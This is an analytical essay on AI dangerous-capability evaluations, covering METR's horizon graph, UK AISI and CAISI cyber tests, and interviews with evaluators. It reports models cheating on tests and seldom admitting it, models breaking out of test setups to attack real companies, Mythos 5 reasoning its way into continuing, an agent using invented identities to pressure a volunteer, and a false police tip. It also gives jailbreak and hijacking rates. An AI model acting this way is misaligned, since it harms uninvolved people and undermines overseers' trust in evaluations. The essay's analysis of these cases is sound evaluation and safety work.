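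Outside that group, people mostly read about the graph in newspapers or share it online. They have no task in common with METR, and few of them see the precise version. Specialists devised the figure to compare models, but, as with climate sensitivity, it has come to stand for a general property, in this case how good AI is. The original conditions are easy to find because METR answers the common misreadings on the same page as the graph, but people can repeat the doubling time without reading that page.

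Because no rule depends on the horizon, a company loses nothing if people accept a high estimate, and it may gain some publicity. That would change if a regulator used the horizon as a capability threshold. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for models with a horizon of 40 hours or more. In February 2026, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR could not have told the regulator whether the model met the threshold.

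## Case reports: cyberattack tests and government evaluators

METR has no legal power over the companies whose models it measures, but governments can pass laws, and the UK and US governments now test models themselves. Much of this work is on cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, does similar work. Both use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of information, the flag, that testers have hidden there.

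### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. Anthropic reported that over a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of flaws that software developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help software companies, researchers and governments fix such flaws before other models could find them. Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the parts of an attack and then combine those parts into a complete one, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026).

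The improvement looked less dramatic on a public benchmark. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the new model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The new model failed about half as many tasks. No CyberGym score required Anthropic to hold the model back. In July, the company's table of capability thresholds had no row for cyberattacks, so Anthropic probably restricted the model by choice and was free to reverse that decision.

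According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, people disagreed about Anthropic's claims, but governments saw a need for independent verification. UK AISI had early access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

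The institute had also built a harder test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

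The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Defenders could lower the success rate a lot, but nobody had measured how likely they were to stop the attack at each step. If that chance were 5 percent at each of the 32 steps, the chance of getting past all of them would be 0.95³², or about 19 percent, and a success rate of 30 percent would fall to about 6 percent. If it were 1 percent, the success rate would fall only to about 22 percent.

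Mythos Preview did not finish the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. It was also still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

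In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by that much in the same direction almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

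Like METR, the institute measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months for cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

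#### The argument about hype

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the institute's April results, and some claimed more than the results supported, about either the model's abilities or its limits. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in the institute's post. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* says that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but the institute had not tested it on any. Quinn reported more accurately that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and wrote that it was too early to judge a "much-hyped" product.

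Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's warnings were partly marketing. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* found "a more nuanced picture" in the UK results. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for Airbus's cybersecurity business, Jowers (2026) urged security staff to focus on the operational burdens the model would bring rather than on the marketing. Willison (2026) answered such doubts in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* by saying that the institute's independent analysis supported Anthropic's claims.

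The institute's tests only partly supported Anthropic's claims. The institute tested the model on practice networks, while Anthropic's boldest claim was about thousands of unknown flaws in real software. To check that number, an outsider would need a list of the flaws and confirmation from the companies that make the software. The model's successors and competitors provided stronger evidence that its attacking skill was real. By July, four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders at most a few months before models with this level of skill were publicly available.

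Much of the disagreement arose because people had different targets in mind and seldom said which. A bank with staff watching its network day and night could reasonably find the April result only mildly worrying, but a small firm years behind on its software updates could not. The phrase "a threat to cybersecurity" covers both cases, so the bank's security chief and the small firm's owner could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether Mythos Preview was such a threat.

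The institute advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, and pointed them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. This is good advice whether Anthropic or the sceptics were right, because the same measures work against human attackers. Anthropic used its findings to decide who could access the model, and the institute used its own to plan simulations with active defenders.

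A mistake would harm people outside this cooperation. If Anthropic exaggerated, researchers and small companies went without a useful tool for no good reason, and if it didn't, the organisations least able to pay for protection were most at risk. Willison cites Drew Breunig's argument that security is becoming a spending contest, in which defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them.

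### Cheating in the tests

A model can also find the flag without showing the skill that the testers want to measure, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking the testers' own software. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and reports that every model the institute examined tried to cheat.

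*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates for five models over 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of two or three points, so the difference between those two models is probably real, but GPT-5.5 at 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 percent are too close to rank. The institute used another AI model to find the cheating and warns that it may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that how a company trains a model matters more than how capable it is.

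Constantin wrote that most of the models would not admit they had done anything wrong. The institute found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. But it thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules, and it doesn't use "cheating" to imply that they intended to deceive.

The main danger in a capability evaluation is a score that is too high. The institute's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing any result, and as far as they know, cheating has not inflated any published score. They can't be certain, because they would also miss cheating that was hidden well enough. Cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and CAISI has built a tool to search its own old transcripts for cheating.

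Cheating is also evidence about a model's propensities. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes all six as capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions given to the models,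 everything was simulated and they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

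#### Anthropic's two readings

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. It reasoned that the models had believed they were in a simulation because Anthropic had told them so. It was also somewhat reassured that the model that stopped was its newest.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. A wider search had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and researchers had experimented on the earlier cases. They restarted a run from a chosen point, changed the evidence the model saw and checked whether it acted differently. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the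 same computer outputs without the task history were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning. The internal research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring. When researchers reran the episode, that model usually kept attacking, so its original decision may have been luck. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

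The September assessment is more convincing because it rests on experiments, whereas the July account relied mainly on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic had only a week to write the July account and had an obvious interest in its explanation, which made the problem look easy to fix. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower figure is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network. Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

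#### The institute's own incident

UK AISI had its own incident the same month. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations. One had invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. To see the most the models could do, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters, so the agents had not escaped.

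How common such behaviour looks depends on which runs one counts. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but few of the 141,006 may have had both an open connection and a target that the model couldn't reach. At the institute, where the connection was always open, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were with Mythos 5, which overstepped in about one in five of its 43 runs, and the other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures measures the rate in ordinary use, where people don't usually tell a model to break into something and the companies' filters are on.

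#### Breakout, accident or advertisement

Press coverage described the incidents in different ways. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue". Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) called the OpenAI case a "containment breach", which fits, since those models had broken through a barrier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) focused on how companies secure their test environments. So did McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. McKerchar had earlier called the Hugging Face case more a story about containment than about an attacker.

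The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* went furthest toward portraying the model as innocent, reporting that the environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". That is close to Anthropic's July explanation, but the article was about the September assessment, in which Anthropic withdrew its claims about what the models believed. The evidence supports a position between rogue and innocent. The models never pursued goals of their own or hid what they were doing from Anthropic, but Mythos 5 ignored good reasons to stop.

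Some analysts wondered whether even this admission was publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one joking that Anthropic was boasting that it had broken into more companies than OpenAI had. The publicity explanation fits poorly with the September assessment, in which Anthropic admitted that its own tests had missed the problem. Another analyst made the better point that none of it would have happened without instructions to attack something.

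#### The complaint from Philadelphia

A test unrelated to hacking upset the Philadelphia police when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

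The tip went to spam and no detective followed it up. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and reminded the company that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). They also wanted AI companies to take all necessary steps to restrict their models (TechRadar, *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*).

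The tip was a trivial demonstration of capability, since anyone can fill in a form. The police cared about how a false lead can affect an investigation and how soon the company would tell them. No capability score measures either, and a company that ranks incidents by technical severity will put this one near the bottom.

#### What officials could do about it

At about the same time, the White House ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). In any investigation, the European Commission would first have to establish that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Anthropic's cyber incidents happened during pre-release tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

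A company could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and that nobody intended these tests to leave the simulation. An official could answer that the organisations were real, regardless of intent. The Act's wording gives the company a reasonable case. But if the company won, a developer would have fewer duties towards strangers when it accidentally lost control of a test than when it carefully planned a real-world one. The argument for the exemption looks weaker for the Philadelphia tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already on the market.

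#### Who had agreed to the test

The incidents led to joint work. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published first. GitHub, the site where programmers share code, helped the UK institute remove what the agents had left behind and notify its users. The organisations could decide whom to warn and what to shut off without agreeing on whether the models were misaligned, because they agreed that unauthorised access had occurred or been attempted.

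Calling these events tests obscured a more basic disagreement. To the people running an evaluation, "test" means that the consequences do not count. The security company, the volunteer programmer and the Philadelphia police had never agreed to take part, so to them the event was an intrusion, an attempted fraud or a false tip. They bore the consequences, while Anthropic and the institute decided how much risk was acceptable. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

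### American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because the Chinese developer publishes their weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish such evaluations. The results below come from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

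| Measure | Result | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model | Quality of the product |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance | Price |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker | Safety of the user |
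| Jailbreaking | That model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests after a common trick, against 8 percent for American models | Misuse by the user |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones | Political influence |
| Downloads | Up nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025 | Market share |

A security manager would want to know about a model's hijacking risk whatever country it came from. The number of downloads matters to security if the model is unsafe, but it matters to trade policy even if the model is safe. The press release describes no matching test for misleading American narratives, so it shows that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing's account of events but doesn't show that American models are neutral.

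Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick concluded from all of these measures that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A low score on cyberattacks is reassuring in a dangerous capability evaluation, but here it counted against the model because CAISI was also comparing products. "Lags behind" can mean that a model is less dangerous or that it is worse value, and Lutnick used the second meaning to support a warning about danger.

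Some of the press treated the evaluation as a security finding. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) led with the hijacking and jailbreaking results and also quoted Lutnick's warning. The evaluation can also be read as trade policy without assuming hidden motives, since CAISI's mission includes both security and trade. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as including testing for cyber and biological risks, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

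An evaluator with a national interest can still measure accurately, and CAISI's later work contains some evidence that it does.

#### Eight months behind

CAISI went on to test Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. To get a single figure from many tests, CAISI borrowed a formula from the theory of exams:

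p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated every θ and δ together from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI converted the gap into months by checking when American models had been at DeepSeek's level.

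The average hides large differences between subjects. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 or came within three points of it. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A private test is harder to train for, which may be why DeepSeek did worse on it. But outsiders can't check a private test, so they have to trust a government that competes with the company it is grading.

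To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, a finding that did not support buying American models.

CAISI was less fair in describing DeepSeek's claims. It wrote that, by DeepSeek's own data, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American policy institute, DeepSeek's technical paper says the model trails the leaders by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The company and the American government therefore differed by two to five months, not the six that CAISI's account implied. CFR applied the lag to a question about rivalry, arguing that Chinese companies were not closing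 the gap.

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, which limits how much the jailbreaking comparison matters for misuse.

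#### Kimi K3 and the two governments

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their first finding was that it performed "significantly below" the leading models at cyberattacks. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The Decoder's headline was "Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin", while TechInformed reported that an open-weight model had completed a simulated network attack.

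Both reports were correct, and which one matters depends on the reader's problem. Someone worried about competition needs to know how far Kimi K3 is behind the leaders, while someone defending a small company needs to know what an attacker can do with it, regardless of American progress. In April the only model that had finished The Last Ones was Mythos Preview, and Anthropic controlled who could use that model. Three months later Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, had finished it too.

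The eight-month lag doesn't hold on this test either. Kimi K3 roughly matched Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, in average steps completed, and was about three months behind Mythos Preview in first completing the test. Both estimates are rough because each model had only ten attempts, but a defender who planned for an eight-month lag would have had much less time than expected.

The Last Ones was a boundary object in Star's full sense for the two institutes. British staff had built it, and the Americans could use its results to track a rival while the British used them to advise organisations on defence. The institutes worked together and shared a result without having to agree on whether the main problem was China or cyberattacks. Moonshot had no part in choosing the tests and could not refuse them, because its weights were about to become public.

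A government's test results can influence which models its agencies and the country's companies buy, even if the testers didn't intend this. If CAISI's mixing of security and trade misleads buyers, the American companies it describes as superior gain customers, Chinese developers lose them, and businesses that could have used a cheaper model pay more. If buyers dismiss a real security finding as trade policy, they expose their own users to hijacked agents. CAISI could reduce both risks by publishing its security results separately from its figures on cost and market share.

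The two governments published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. The governments could warn defenders about the release but had no authority to delay it, so they had less power over it than Anthropic had over the release of Mythos Preview.

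## Interviews and fieldwork with the people who make and use evaluations

Test reports rarely record what the people who ordered, ran or read the tests hoped to learn, but several research teams have asked them. None of the studies covers only dangerous capability evaluations, so their findings apply best to work that is similar across evaluations, such as choosing test questions or explaining a score to an official.

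### What people want from a score

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024) about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All three groups used scores to rank models, and a ranking was often enough for researchers. One research team leader said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Product and policy staff also had to know whether a model was good enough to use, which they couldn't learn from a ranking. A policy researcher wanted to understand "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". An engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier.

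Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low benchmark score can stop a model, but a high score isn't enough to clear it. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project. But a software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, so practice probably varies between workplaces. A low score on a dangerous capability test instead helps to clear the model for release. A company that wrongly trusts a low score on a weapons test may therefore release a dangerous model, while the same mistake with a product benchmark loses a team time and money.

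Government evaluators need both technical detail and a short answer. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed technical and policy staff between February and April 2026, including three people who evaluate models for government agencies. The paper lists 12 participants but elsewhere counts ten interviews. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough information to rerun a test. Everyone in the policy group, which included the three government evaluators, wanted to know who had reported a result. They also wanted clear conclusions, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details.

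Reuel and colleagues built a website that presents the same record in two ways. The research view lists the missing settings, while the summary view has a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Readers can switch between the two, much as Star thought people should be able to move between the loose and precise versions of a boundary object. The site also shows where published results conflict. Three organisations tested GPT-5 on the same mathematics benchmark and published scores ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 percent. An official who had seen only one of these scores would have had no reason to doubt it. Participants said they liked the site, but they were talking to the people who had built it and may have been less critical as a result.

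Campaigners and lawyers had different complaints. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova held one-hour sessions in 2023 with 13 people from civil society and six legal experts. Each participant picked a type of document that companies publish about their AI systems, such as a model card or system card, and thought aloud while reading a real example. The examples described ordinary products such as face detection, but companies report dangerous capabilities in similar documents.

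Many participants thought the documents covered the company's concerns instead of their own. One researcher objected to a face detection model card's focus on accuracy because "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". An attorney wanted to know "what policy choices are embedded in seemingly technical decisions". Another participant saw the title "Transparency Note" and expected Microsoft to be open about something, but thought the text mainly made customers responsible for using the product well. Participants also suspected that companies published documents for their most presentable models. Some feared that a list of limitations would make people accept a bad product, since the company could disclose the faults and keep selling it.

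Kawakami and colleagues worked for a technology company, and some people refused to take part because the industry was paying for the study. The researchers warn that their sample may therefore lean towards people who support the industry's efforts. Participants were still very critical, which makes it more likely that such complaints are common outside the industry. The participants' suspicions about companies' motives are weaker evidence, because they were mostly judging from finished documents.

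### Who decides what counts as harmful

Red-teamers often work from datasets of prompts designed to make a model misbehave. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Twenty saw the work as searching a huge space of possible prompts for ones that break the model, and they usually measured how many attacks succeeded. The other two saw it as detecting unacceptable content, and they measured how well a system's decisions matched labels people had assigned in advance.

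The ten who reused datasets mostly kept the original definitions of harm, but one removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with the labels. Another chose mainly prompts about illegal activities because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. A student working abroad struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there was different from at home. Later users of a dataset see a category called "harmful" and may never learn about such decisions.

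Participants also found it hard to say when an attack had succeeded. A model asked how to build a bomb may reply with made-up instructions that would never work. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, the model answers 300 of them, and 30 of those answers would really help an attacker. The success rate is 30 percent if any answer counts, but 3 percent if only useful ones do. Both figures are correct, so a company could cite the lower one and a newspaper the higher one.

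Telling useful instructions from useless ones takes expertise. One participant said that only professionals could judge an answer about making poison gas, yet none of the 22 reported working with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Such experts are more often involved in the biological tests that companies run before a release, for which OpenAI and others have hired specialists. The study left out datasets about security exploits.

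Members of the public have even less say. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". In most of the exercises they describe, organisers gather a group, give it access to a system, invite it to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results. The public therefore tests systems that companies have already built and has no part in deciding what to build.

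They still value the events as a way for people to learn how these systems fail. But they want the public involved earlier, and they want red-teamers to examine the organisation behind a model as well as its answers, as military and security red teams often do, because prompting a model for an evening can't show whether the decision to release it was reckless. Public participation has to be limited when the capabilities being tested are dangerous. For example, members of the public should not be given a model without safeguards and asked to test whether it will help with a pathogen. But people without technical training could still help decide how much risk is acceptable.

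Numbers may also have more influence than explanations. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews with technologists, found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and measurement, while work based on lived experience did not. If the same is true of public red-teaming, a count of successful attacks will matter more than a participant's account of why an answer was harmful.

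### What people say and what they do

Interviewers depend on people's descriptions of their own work, which may be tidier than the work itself. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues would have found it hard to watch red-teamers, because companies keep red-teaming confidential and academics usually do the same until they publish. They asked about datasets that participants had already released, which makes it harder for participants to idealise the work.

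Nearly all the technical evaluators Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they cared about being able to repeat a test. But in 180 cases in their records where a developer and an outside party had reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained about 17 percent of them. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database doesn't include, and the interviewees did not write all of these reports. Even so, the gap suggests that evaluators' stated priorities are a poor guide to what published results contain.

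Company staff are also the hardest people to recruit. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited 3 of the 16 industry practitioners they invited (19 percent) and 19 of the 60 others (32 percent). Those who refused may work under stricter secrecy rules or have more awkward things to say. Small interview studies can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. None of the 22 participants worked with outside experts, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to about 13 percent of all practitioners doing so.

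### A tool for arguing about results

Landa-Oregi and colleagues built software for the EU's regulatory sandboxes. A company first describes its system and the system's purpose. Technical experts then choose tests, and everyone involved can comment on the results in a shared dashboard. The software keeps a tamper-proof log of changes and produces a report for the authority to assess.

The team revised the design in response to three rounds of feedback. It first described the idea to ten people at a technology conference, and only those with technical backgrounds really understood it. It showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and to 60 at a workshop that included national authorities. These audiences still found it too technical, and pointed out that some companies couldn't work out which legal category their system belonged to. The team added a questionnaire to help companies identify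 the category, and simple checklists for lower-risk systems. At the next year's conference it presented the new version to 30 people in a session and about 40 individually, and reports that both technical and non-technical visitors received it well.

Nobody has yet tried the tool in a working sandbox. The demonstrations are decent evidence of what officials find hard to follow, but visitors at a conference have nothing to lose by agreeing. Developing countries accepted the Bali Box until they saw how it would disadvantage them, and a company might also cooperate less once a test result threatened its product. The team couldn't publish what participants said because of confidentiality agreements, so readers can't check how the team interpreted the feedback.

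Landa-Oregi and colleagues conclude that people in sandboxes lack a shared understanding more than they lack information. Outside evaluators of the most advanced models often lack information as well, because the developer controls it.

### Who can stand between the groups

An evaluator trusted by companies, officials and the public could explain a result to all of them, as a boundary organisation is supposed to do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes why such trust is hard to earn. Companies set the terms whether they hire evaluators or invite them in unpaid. A hired evaluator has a reason to please the client, while an unpaid one still needs an invitation and may have to accept limits on what it can publish.

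*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that people who test models without an invitation can lose access or face legal threats. It also cites calls for a "safe harbour" that would protect researchers who test in good faith.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. An embedded evaluator can see much more than an outside one, but also comes to rely on the company's goodwill and gets to know its staff. Kalkar and colleagues write that there had already been tensions over publishing findings, and they worry that people will come to see independent evaluation as something done inside a company on its terms.

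New state laws address parts of this problem. Under a law passed in September 2026, California will decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation, but companies do not have to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the developer must "retain" the auditor, so it apparently still chooses who does the audit. Connecticut is planning a pilot in which the state selects up to five organisations. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, and discuss collecting the money in a fund that would pay evaluators.

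Critics also accuse evaluators of sharing an ideology. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre that hosted a talk on this work, members have spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures they keep a say in debates about AI. If a company's safety staff, its outside evaluator and the responsible official all come from this community, they may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question.

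The community is less uniform than this suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher asked 17 AI safety experts a standard list of questions. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a summary of the same interviews, reports more opposition to the standard views than the researcher had expected. A common background also does not prevent people from measuring something correctly. The charge of bias is most plausible when it concerns the choice of what to test, because even a perfectly accurate biology test does not examine everyday harms.

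Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves belong to evaluation organisations, answer that lawmakers should decide which risks need independent checks. Evaluators would then apply those criteria rather than set their own priorities. This would make the choice more accountable, although lawmakers will probably ask evaluators for advice. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to check many systems beyond the most advanced models, which would bring organisations like theirs more work. Another kind of answer is METR's published code and data, which critics who share none of its assumptions can check.

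### Why access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. Evaluators with access still need the right material, enough time and a test relevant to the question. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for example, the evaluators investigating how OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face could not query the model involved or directly examine important infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

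Even evaluators with good access can test the wrong thing. Many of them test a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that models' output depended on factors such as whether they could search the web. Tests that use only the API and count correct answers can therefore miss how the finished product behaves, including whether its safeguards hold.

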